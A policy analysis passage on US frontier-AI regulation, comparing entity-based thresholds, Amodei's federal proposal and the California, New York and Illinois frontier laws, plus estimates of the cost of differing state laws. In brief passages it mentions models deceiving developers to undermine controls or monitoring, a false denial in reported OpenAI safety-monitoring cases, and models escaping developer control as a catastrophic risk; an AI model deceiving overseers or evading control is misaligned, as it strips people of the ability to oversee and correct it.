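Regulating the company also avoids having to define a "new" model. Developers constantly adjust their models and add tools, and requiring a full report after every change would make little sense. Under an entity-based law, a company could instead report at fixed intervals on any new dangerous abilities in the models it was training, storing or running, and report major decisions in between. The law could also require it to publish a document describing how its models are supposed to behave. *Be It Enacted*, another Hyperdimensional essay, includes draft statutory language for such a document.

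The proposal isn't meant to replace every other rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave aside narrow systems, such as software that processes insurance claims, so the warehouse's hiring program would need its own law. The trigger also doesn't determine how strict the rules are. It could lead to a yearly disclosure or to inspections as intensive as those at a nuclear plant, and Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on which it should be.

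### What if a small firm builds a dangerous model?

A developer might divide its research among subsidiaries so that none of them spends $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law has dealt with this tactic before, for instance through tests in banking and labor law for whether separate companies are under common control. Because there are so few firms at the frontier, it would also be easy to notice if one suddenly split into smaller companies.

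They find it harder to answer the objection that a small firm could build a dangerous model. If dangerous abilities spread widely, they write, regulating large developers may not be enough, but it will still be necessary because the most advanced models will bring risks of their own. If only a manageable number of smaller firms were building models that could help with biological weapons, lawmakers could write a separate entity-based law for them. Beyond that, strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They would therefore invest heavily in defenses, including ones that use frontier models, and they admit they have no very good answer for the remaining risks.

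This is mostly a concession, and a reasonable one if new dangers appear first at the largest companies, since the law would then give the government some warning. But the warning may be short. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. Better algorithms also make any given ability cheaper. If the cost falls by two-thirds each year, a project that needs $1 billion today will need about $110 million in two years. A spending threshold might identify the leading companies for a long time, as Ball and Ramakrishnan say, and still miss a growing number of firms that can build what those companies had two years earlier.

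### Spending, revenue and compute as measures of size

Different measures of size can cover completely different companies. The comparison below applies three possible tests to four invented companies: more than $1 billion a year spent on AI research, more than $500 million a year in revenue, and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

| Company | AI research spending | Revenue | Largest model | Test it meets |
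|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research lab with no products | $3 billion | None | 8 × 10^25 | Spending |
| Maker of office software | $200 million | $20 billion | 5 × 10^24 | Revenue |
| Startup with one very large model | $400 million | $50 million | 2 × 10^26 | Compute |
| Small firm that distills other models | $30 million | $5 million | 10^24 | None |

A law that required a company to meet all three tests would cover none of these companies, while one that required only one test would cover the software maker, which is rich but has no frontier model. Recent state laws mostly use revenue to sort developers that have already passed a compute threshold. This approach excludes the software maker, but it also leaves out the research lab.

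Revenue is the easiest of the three to check, because companies already keep accounts for tax purposes and often have them audited. It is also the least connected to danger. The lab in the table earns nothing but might have the most capable model of the four. The upper tiers of the FRONTIER Act, which require both spending and revenue, would not cover the lab even if it used more than 10^26 operations to train a model.

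Spending reflects a company's ambitions more closely, and its budget gives some advance notice. But accountants have to decide which spending counts, and in which year. If a developer buys $2 billion of chips that last five years, they could record $2 billion this year or $400 million in each of the five years, and a threshold between those amounts would cover the developer only under the first method. A large technology company would also have to separate its spending on general-purpose models from its spending on other research. These questions are no easier than deciding how to count fine-tuning and synthetic data when measuring compute, though accountants have more practice with them.

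Companies that use the same amount of compute to train a model can also differ in total spending, because they do different amounts of research for each model they release. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs made up 10 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute. At that share, a company with a $100 million training run would spend $1 billion on research compute in total. At MiniMax's 23 percent, it would spend about $435 million, so a company could train an equally expensive model and stay well below the spending threshold, depending on its other research costs.

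A law can combine the tests more usefully. As a possible intermediate step, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that training one model above 10^26 operations could bring the whole company under the law, including its security and internal use of AI. That would cover the startup. If meeting their $1 billion spending test were also enough, the law would cover the lab too, but not the software maker. Neither test would cover the small firm, so the law would need another way to reach it, such as a quick capability test or a regulator's power to designate particular models.

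### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a federal law in November 2026 that would apply mainly to companies at the frontier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) lists five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and slower development at the frontier. Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and opposes a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei had already argued in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that transparency laws were not enough.

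*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the plan as covering all frontier AI companies. Much of the plan fits Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea of regulating the developer as a whole. An evaluator with an employee's access can see security failures and internal uses of AI that a test of one finished model would miss. But the speed limits would also need a capability test, because someone has to decide when a new model is "much stronger" than the last.

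In December, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". The term describes regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control, often by burdening their competitors. Anthropic has interests at stake. Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, after Amodei's first essay on the subject in September, that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

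Whether the charge is fair depends a lot on who is covered. If the law applied to every developer, a fixed compliance cost would favor the richest. An annual cost of $20 million is 0.2 percent of a $10 billion research budget but 40 percent of a $50 million one. A high size threshold would exempt the smaller company. The richest covered companies would still have an advantage over the others, since the same $20 million is 2 percent of a $1 billion budget. A company just below the threshold might also hesitate to grow past it.

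The waiting period could work against Anthropic. If it began only when a company had a much stronger model, it would apply first to whichever company was ahead, giving rivals 60 to 90 days to catch up. A limit on everyone's pace would be more likely to preserve the leader's position. Karpf reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favorably to the September essay, which makes a scheme to hurt those two rivals less plausible. The rules could still favor all the large companies at the expense of newcomers.

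Some safety advocates worried instead that Anthropic wanted rules that were too weak. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the company's draft bill, which leaked in October, would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that critics said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it. Those numbers describe how severe a harm must be, but a usable risk threshold would also specify how likely the harm must be and who besides the developer estimates that likelihood.

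## How do California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier models?

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier models since Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and the three laws share most of their wording. Their damage and casualty figures match those in Anthropic's draft bill. The laws cover companies based on compute and revenue, but a covered company's duties depend largely on its own assessment of risk.

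Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after the veto. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch", with transparency as its main tool. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states.

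New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was originally stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, but only after the legislature agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original version imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments replaced the original text with one close to California's and set the act to take effect on January 1, 2027.

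Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Senate Bill 315 on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Like New York's law, it takes effect on January 1, 2027, but two of its main duties start a year later. As of early December 2026, only California's law is in force.

The terms below come from *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in the online archive AGORA; the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

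| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold for heavier duties | More than $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from one incident | Same | Same |
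| Published framework | Yes | Yes | From January 1, 2028 |
| Incident report | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from January 1, 2028 |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; a financial regulator handles registration | Attorney general; the emergency management agency handles registration |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

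All three states require the developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### What a covered company must do

Any company that trains a frontier model, whatever its revenue, must publish a short report when it releases the model. The report must give a way to contact the company, the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. The company must also report serious incidents to the state, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. California and Illinois protect employees who work on these risks if they report a danger or a violation.

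The heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue passed $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its parent company and other affiliates. It must publish a frontier AI framework and review it every year. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages risks from using its models internally. When the company releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. A system card like Anthropic's can meet this requirement.

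These laws therefore contain capability thresholds, but each company writes its own. One developer could adopt thresholds like Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2, while another could choose much looser ones. The thresholds have legal force because the laws also require each company to comply with the framework it has published. If a company promises in its framework to add extra security for any model that reaches a certain level, and then releases such a model without it, the attorney general can seek a fine. The company may change the promise, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

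None of the three laws forbids the release of a dangerous model, although SB 1047 would have. But they do cover a developer's internal use of its models, which a rule about finished products could not. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from that use.

The incident-reporting rules are narrow. A developer has to report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if it leads to death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. It must also report a model that deceives it to undermine its controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. It isn't clear that the October cases involving OpenAI's safety monitoring would qualify, since the one false denial came afterwards. The developer makes the first judgment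 about whether an incident meets the definition.

New York and Illinois also require a kind of registration. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state unless it files a statement naming its main owners and contacts and pays a share of the cost of administering the law. New York's new office, inside the Department of Financial Services, can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so the law could become stricter without another vote by the legislature.

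Only Illinois requires an outside audit. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the findings. The auditor gets the unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied and how well its internal controls work. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The audit will check whether the developer keeps its promises, but the auditor doesn't have to test the model or judge whether the promises were strict enough. One draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits starting in 2030, a delay that the Assembly committee said would give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, but the final law left audits out.

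The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of $500 million, the revenue threshold for a large developer. SB 1047 would have allowed much larger fines, as the EU AI Act does. But a company that breaks several promises could face several fines, and a public lawsuit might cost it more than the penalty.

### A large lab with a model of 5 × 10^26 operations

Every duty described above applies to a lab with $10 billion in revenue and a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, about as many as xAI used for Grok 4. The lab already needs a framework in California. It will have to register in New York and Illinois and report incidents there within 72 hours starting in January, and it will have to hire an auditor starting in 2028.

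A lab with the same model and no revenue has far fewer duties. Unless a rich company owns it, it isn't a large developer, so it needs no framework or audit. It has to publish a report only if it releases the model. It would still have to report incidents, but the fines for not doing so apply only to large developers. A well-funded research lab could therefore build one of the most powerful models in the world without releasing it and have to tell the public almost nothing about it.

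Outsiders can't easily tell which companies fall into the top group. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that in May Epoch AI was tracking only three models above 10^26: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. The true number is probably higher because of undisclosed models.

### A highly capable model of 5 × 10^25 operations

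Suppose a lab's best model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, Epoch AI's median estimate for GPT-5. If the lab has never trained or started to train one with more compute, none of the three laws applies to it, no matter how rich the lab is or how capable the model is.

If the same lab has also trained a model above 10^26, it is a frontier developer, but the framework, the release reports and the incident reports cover only its *frontier models*, so they don't apply to the better, smaller model. California's protection for employees is an exception, because it covers warnings about catastrophic risk from any general-purpose model at a frontier developer, including one below 10^26.

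Later training could bring the model into scope, because all three laws count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Slightly more than 5 × 10^25 further operations would take it past the threshold. The laws don't mention the compute used to train a parent model for distillation. According to CSIS, an earlier version of the RAISE Act would have covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, but New York's legislators removed that provision.

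California's legislators acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be necessary to close this gap. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can check. The department can only advise, so changing the threshold will take another bill. CSIS suggests that states consider a power like the EU's to designate particular smaller models.

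### A start-up that adapts an open-weight model

Suppose a start-up downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it with another 10^22. The result is still a frontier model, because the count includes the original training. But California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. The start-up used a ten-thousandth of the threshold, so it has no duties. Illinois's definition is looser, and a regulator might argue that the original training counts toward the start-up's compute too, but on the natural reading the start-up has no duties there either.

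This spares thousands of small companies from writing safety frameworks for models they barely changed. But if the start-up strips out the model's safeguards, nobody has to assess the altered version. The original developer must assess its own model before release, and a careful developer would consider what people might do with the weights. However, it can't recall the weights once it has released them.

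On one reading of the California and New York laws, a frontier model could have no frontier developer if two companies split its training. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. If another company trained it further with 7 × 10^25, the total would be almost 1.1 × 10^26, above the 10^26 threshold for a frontier model, but neither company would have reached the threshold itself. At about 10^18 operations per dollar, the extra training would cost around $70 million, so few start-ups could afford it.

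### A hospital that ranks patients

A hospital that uses a model to rank patients by how urgently they need a scan has no duties under any of the three laws if it hasn't trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. This is true even if it licenses the largest model on the market.

The company that built that model may have to publish a framework, but the framework covers only catastrophic risk, and a faulty ranking would rarely qualify. However many people are harmed, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. A single ranking error that led to the deaths of 60 patients would exceed the numerical threshold but still fall outside the definition.

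Malpractice and discrimination law would still apply to the hospital, but Colorado's new use-based law exempts most hospital decisions about patients.

### Why modest bills passed

CSIS compared six state bills on frontier models with the EU's code of practice, international commitments by AI companies, and a proposal from Anthropic. It found that the strictest bills had failed, while modest ones resembling leading companies' existing practices had become law.

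None of the later bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan kept SB 1047's shutdown requirement. New York dropped from its bill a ban on releasing high-risk models, a duty to use outside evaluators and protection for whistleblowers. California added outside audits to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed them before the final vote. CSIS suggests that SB 53 then had a "lock-in effect", as New York and Massachusetts moved their bills closer to SB 53's final text.

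CSIS analyzed only six bills, and those in Michigan and Massachusetts were still pending when it finished in June 2026. Illinois is a partial exception because its enacted law kept the audit requirement. CSIS lists the Illinois reporting deadline as 15 days, but the enacted law sets it at 72 hours. Still, the bills clearly resemble industry practice. According to California's law, the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily.

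Making a voluntary promise legally binding has some value, because the company can no longer quietly ignore it when a competitor gets ahead. The value depends on how good the promise was. CSIS cites a 2025 safety index in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. In another rating it cites, the best company scored 34 percent for the maturity of its risk management. A law that mostly copies industry practice will have the same weaknesses, unless public scrutiny pushes companies to write stricter frameworks.

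The three laws are similar, which makes them easier to comply with. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argues that the states have created "what is essentially a national framework" without Congress. That is nearly true for the published framework and release reports, because one set of documents could satisfy all three states with small changes.

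### Enforcement in 2026

The first public dispute over SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". The Midas Project argued that even if OpenAI's rules were unclear, the company should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune that the alleged violation was especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires only that a company adopt a plan of its own choosing, follow it and be honest about it. The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

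The accusation shows how a company's control over its framework can complicate enforcement, because the company can defend whichever reading of an ambiguous promise suits it best. OpenAI's framework duties under SB 53 also may not have covered GPT-5.3-Codex. They did not apply if the model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and it was not among the three models that CSIS listed as above that threshold in May.

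California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has been adding staff with AI expertise through a new oversight program, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). The xAI investigation concerns sexual images made with the company's tools, which SB 53 does not cover. In September Bonta opened an investigation into OpenAI over a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report, Bonta was monitoring the industry's compliance with consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights law. So far, older and broader laws seem to have been at least as useful to the state as its frontier statute.

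It is hard to judge from public information how well companies are complying. Developers send incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services in confidence, and these reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Starting January 1, 2027, the office must produce yearly reports with anonymized totals.

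## Do differing state laws hold back innovation?

One set of documents can nearly satisfy all three frontier laws, so most of the patchwork that companies complain about must come from other state legislation. State legislators introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 144, according to *2025 State of State AI Policy* by MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients. In 2024 they introduced about 635 and enacted 99. By March 2026 they had introduced another 1,561, already more than in all of 2025, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026*.

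The number of new laws has not grown in the same way. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counted 109 AI laws in 29 states by July 1, compared with 121 in 39 states by the same date a year earlier. California and several other states were still in session, so the total for 2026 will be higher.

### What the laws cover

Trackers report different numbers of state AI laws because they define an AI law differently. For 2025, MultiState counted 144 and Brennen's center at New York University counted 159, while *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) put the number at roughly 100. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counts only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. It found 210, of which 20 had passed by October. MultiState's broader definition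 includes self-driving cars, facial recognition, study committees and money for AI education.

MultiState also sorts the 144 laws by whom they bind.

| What the law does | Laws in 2025 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts deepfakes | 67 | Texas makes websites remove sexual deepfakes within 72 hours of a request |
| Requires nothing of anyone | 27 | Mississippi set up a task force to study AI |
| Binds only government | 22 | California police must disclose when AI helped write a report |
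| Binds private developers or deployers | 28 | Nevada bars utilities from letting AI make the final decision to cut off service in an emergency |

Most of the 28 laws in the last row apply to one trade or product, and two are the frontier laws of California and New York. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), an earlier list of 26, includes rules for health insurers, therapy chatbots, rent-setting software and food delivery apps, but none specifically for hiring. Legislators did propose hiring rules. In the Future of Privacy Forum's chart of 2025 bills, 9.6 percent concerned employment, compared with 14.6 percent on government use, 3.8 percent on chatbots and 2.9 percent on frontier or foundation models.

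In 2026 chatbots became the main subject of state AI laws. By July, eight Republican-controlled states and six Democratic-controlled states had passed laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, or on similar products. At least six new laws limited how health insurers use AI. Illinois passed the only new law on frontier AI, although Connecticut protected whistleblowers at frontier developers. Brennen reports a "near total collapse" of broad laws against algorithmic discrimination.

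A raw count of bills greatly overstates how many rules a company has to follow, and it is an even poorer measure of whether those rules conflict. On average, fewer than 15 percent of state bills become law. New York legislators often introduce the same bill in both chambers, and MultiState counts both. Some laws in the total help AI companies, for example by letting them test products under relaxed rules. But a count can also understate the burden, because a single law can bind thousands of employers, and the count omits agency rules, such as California's on automated decisions.

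The effect on a company depends on how many of the laws apply to its own product. Frontier models dominate the national debate, but their developers face only three laws, which are similar. A start-up that offers a companion chatbot nationwide may face laws in as many as 16 states, including the two that California and New York passed in 2025.

### How differences cost money

Obeying any law costs something, so the cost of a patchwork is only the extra amount that comes from the laws being different. Suppose one state's chatbot law costs a company F dollars a year, and adapting to each additional state costs d. With n states, the company pays

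F + (n − 1) × d

Suppose a company spends $200,000 to comply with the first state's law and another $20,000 for each of nine other states, for a total of $380,000. A national law as strict as the first state's would save the company $180,000. If the other nine states had copied the first state's law, so that each added only $2,000, the national law would save $18,000. Estimates of what regulation costs often include the cost of complying with the first law, which a national law of the same strictness would not remove.

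These costs are mostly fixed, so they burden small companies most. A lawyer takes about as long to read a statute for a small client as for a large one. Legislators can exempt small companies, as they mostly did in the frontier laws but not in Colorado's new law on automated decisions.

Lawsuits can add to the cost. Oregon's 2026 chatbot law lets individuals sue, and a start-up may settle a weak claim because winning in court would cost more. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups, warns that this invites bad-faith claims.

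Uncertainty about the law also costs businesses money. Colorado employers, for example, had to plan for three successive start dates and two different laws because a single legislature changed its mind. Congress could also delay or rewrite a national law, so preemption would reduce this kind of uncertainty only if Congress proved steadier than the states.

A company can avoid most of the cost of differing state laws by following the strictest large state's rules everywhere instead of running several versions of a product, but customers in other states then pay for rules that their own legislators never passed. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois frontier bill and, according to Engine, described the result as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set the standard for the whole market. Engine worries that rules written for the largest developers will still affect start-ups that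 build on their models. The three frontier laws generally put no duties on those start-ups, so any effect would have to come through higher prices for the models or reduced access to them.

### Duties that differ and duties that clash

The three frontier laws set different deadlines for reporting a serious incident, but a company can meet all of them by reporting within 72 hours, the shortest deadline, in every state.

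Other differences require more than one version of a product. Illinois bars AI from conducting therapy. Utah allows mental health chatbots if they disclose that they aren't human and follow limits on advertising and the sale of users' data. A company can obey both states' laws by selling its chatbot in Utah and blocking it in Illinois, but it then loses its Illinois customers and has to work out where each user is.

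Two states' laws truly conflict when a single act must comply with both and can't. Suppose one state required developers to publish the full results of testing their models for biological-weapons risks, and another made it a crime to publish them. A web page reaches readers in both states, so a developer covered by both laws would have to break one.

Real examples of conflict between state AI laws are hard to find. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, written for the liberal Center for American Progress, Alvarez (2025) says such conflict might still arise. Alvarez expects Congress to step in if it does, as it did in the 1990s after courts disagreed about the liability of online platforms.

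Laws in Tennessee and Washington State come fairly close to making it impossible to comply with both. On Engine's reading, a 2026 Tennessee law makes it a felony to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support or simulate human conversation. A developer usually trains a model once for the whole country, so it can't easily leave a trait out for Tennessee alone. Washington requires companion chatbots to respond to users who express thoughts of self-harm. A company could probably satisfy both laws by showing a prewritten message with a crisis line number, but the laws could still lead a cautious company to offer a worse product.

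### The trillion-dollar privacy estimate

The best-known figure for the cost of differing state laws concerns privacy. In *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws*, Castro, Dascoli and Diebold (2022) estimated that 50 state privacy laws would cost businesses outside the states that passed them $98 billion to $112 billion a year, or more than $1 trillion over ten years. They wrote the paper for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that wants Congress to override state privacy laws.

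They counted the privacy restrictions each state had passed from 2003 to 2021. They added every other state's restrictions to that count, weighted by the other state's share of the national economy in retail, finance and advertising, and multiplied the result by a measure of how heavily each industry relies on software. Then they compared this score with industry profits across 3,984 combinations of state, industry and year, allowing for the size of each state's economy and for differences between years and between industries. Each additional point on the score was associated with 0.39 percent lower profits.

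They applied that figure to a scenario in which all 50 states pass privacy laws over 15 years, some strict and some mild. By the end, the total cost would reach $239 billion a year, including $112 billion for complying with other states' laws.

The method has a basic problem as evidence about a patchwork, because the score doesn't measure whether state laws differ. Fifty identical laws would produce the same $112 billion as 50 different ones with the same number of restrictions. The estimate therefore covers the cost of being regulated by other states, and much of that cost would remain under a national law. ITIF had earlier estimated that overly strict privacy rules could cause $104 billion of market inefficiencies.

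The result is also less certain than suggested by the range of $98 billion to $112 billion, which only reflects the difference between 32 and 50 states having laws. The statistical margin of error on the 0.39 percent alone would put the figure for 50 states anywhere from about $47 billion to $177 billion. This wider range also assumes that privacy laws caused the lower profits. By 2021 only three states had passed comprehensive privacy laws, and California's had taken effect in January 2020, just before the pandemic. Anything else that hurt data-heavy businesses in California during those years could have distorted the result.

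Castro and colleagues checked their model against a 2019 report for California's attorney general. They estimated that the state's law costs Californian businesses $46 billion a year, which they considered similar to the report's $55 billion. However, the report's figure was the cost of initial compliance, not a yearly one, so the similarity doesn't support their estimate.

States have since passed laws more slowly than the scenario assumed, and those laws have been more alike. The scenario assumed that 32 states would have laws after five years. Four years after the estimate came out, 20 states had them, and most followed Virginia's model, according to Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. Crenshaw still wants a federal law because California and Maryland have gone further than the rest.

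ITIF's *Our Supporters* currently lists Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia as donors. These are general contributions and don't show that any company paid for the 2022 study, but many of the donors would benefit from its recommendation. The study's dollar figure is also a poor guide to AI laws, because privacy laws apply to a great many ordinary businesses that hold customer data, while frontier laws apply to a handful of developers. Laws on hiring software are more like privacy laws in this respect, though few states have them.

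### Venture investment after Europe's privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. Three economists, Jia, Jin and Wagman, compared venture investment in the EU and the United States before and after that date. According to a summary by the Common Sense Institute (2025), a business-friendly think tank in Colorado, they found 17 to 26 percent fewer deals in the EU and roughly 34 to 40 percent less money per deal, relative to the United States.

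This is stronger evidence than an assumed cost, because it compares real investments and uses the American market to account for global swings in investment. But the paper dates from 2018, so it covers at most seven months after the law took effect, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave. The gap between the two markets may also have widened because money moved from Europe to America, in which case the world as a whole lost less investment than Europe did.

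Advocates of a single American framework should be careful with this study. The GDPR replaced differing national rules with one law for the whole EU, and Castro and colleagues describe this harmonization as one of the law's main purposes. If the study is right, investment fell after Europe's rules became more uniform, probably because the new law was demanding. The study suggests that strict rules, including national ones, can discourage start-ups, but it doesn't show what happens when 50 states regulate separately.

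### Forty thousand jobs in Colorado

The most widely quoted figure about a state AI law is the Common Sense Institute's August 2025 projection that Colorado's 2024 act would leave the state with about 40,000 fewer jobs in 2030. The institute assumed that the act would raise production costs by 1 percent in finance, housing, health care, education, insurance and legal services, then used REMI, a commercial model of regional economies, to calculate the effect on jobs.

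Nobody had measured the 1 percent cost increase. The institute called it "highly conservative" and said it had little data and wanted to show how much damage even a small cost could do. If the true increase were a tenth of a percent, a roughly proportional model would project about 4,000 lost jobs. Health care accounts for the largest share of the projected losses, at over 13,300 jobs, but the replacement law exempts most hospital decisions about patients.

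A different calculation in the same report starts from what companies spend on technology in their human resources departments. It assumes that the act would raise this spending by 10 percent, or $99 million across the state, which leads to a loss of about 1,500 jobs in 2030. This estimate should be lower than the headline figure because it covers only personnel decisions. The 10 percent is also a guess, but readers can compare the $99 million with the price of an assessment and a few hours of a lawyer's time.

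The institute also used the GDPR study to project that the wider technology sector could lose 30,359 jobs. It first assumed that Colorado's venture investment would fall by about 40 percent, as the money raised per European deal had, and got a loss of 764 jobs. It then applied the same 40 percent to the technology sector's whole contribution to the state's economic growth, which made the loss about 40 times as large. But Jia, Jin and Wagman's result was about venture deals, not the output of established companies.

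Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw used the institute's method and model to estimate that requirements like Colorado's could eliminate 92,000 jobs nationwide by slowing small businesses' investment in AI. A 1 percent fall in productivity could eliminate up to 713,000. Crenshaw described the 1 percent as the institute's projection, but the institute had taken it from a study of Florida and noted that the study had assumed it. Neither figure measures the effect of differing state laws, because if every state had Colorado's requirements, companies would face one rule across the country.

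### What do we know about AI itself?

There is little direct evidence on AI. Writing for a technology trade association, Jones (2026) says in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* that inconsistent state rules can raise compliance costs and make new technologies harder to develop, but gives no figure for either effect. Engine says that a company with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations. This is plausible for chatbots, but Engine doesn't report what any start-up spent or which products start-ups gave up.

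The Colorado Sun's opinion piece *Colorado's AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026) cites a Colorado Chamber Foundation report that the 2024 act helped cause a "tech-exodus". Companies can react to a law before it takes effect, so the claim could be true. But companies may also leave because of taxes, rents or the supply of engineers, and those that want the law repealed have a reason to blame it. To separate these causes, a researcher would have to compare technology jobs and investment in Colorado with those in similar states before and after May 2024.

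There is better evidence that a single state with a strict law can lose access to AI products. Illinois's 2008 biometric privacy law requires companies to get written consent before collecting data such as face scans, and lets individuals sue. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one case. Castro and colleagues report that Nest, which makes smart home devices, left facial recognition out of its products for Illinois customers, and that Clearview AI, a face-search company, pulled out of the state.

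Whether that counts as lost innovation depends on the product. Someone who wanted a doorbell that recognizes visitors is worse off, while someone who didn't want to be in a face-search database may be better off. In both cases, a strict law backed by lawsuits caused this. People in other states could still buy the products, but a national law with the same terms might have removed them everywhere.

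The claim that *differences* between state AI laws are slowing innovation is reasonable for small companies in heavily regulated niches such as chatbots, but it hasn't yet been shown, and the large dollar and job figures don't measure the effect of those differences. Better evidence on AI would be hard to produce yet, because most of the broad state laws either haven't taken effect or are less than a year old.

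### What states offer in return

Supporters of state action say that states can move faster than Congress, and so far they have. From 2023 to 2025, states passed 27 laws that affect private developers and deployers, while Congress passed one, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026). The federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including deepfakes. But speed is less of an advantage if legislators have to redo the work, as Colorado's did.

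States also protect people where Congress has passed no equivalent rule. Nebraska bars health insurers' reviewers from denying care as medically unnecessary based solely on an algorithm's output. Maryland and Texas passed similar limits in 2025. Without these laws, patients would have to rely on older insurance rules that may not mention software. Alvarez stresses this kind of protection but concedes that small companies' worries about cost may have some basis. Alvarez doesn't estimate how many people the laws have helped. An estimate would be useful because a patchwork of state laws that costs insurers a few million dollars could still be worthwhile if it prevents many wrongful denials.

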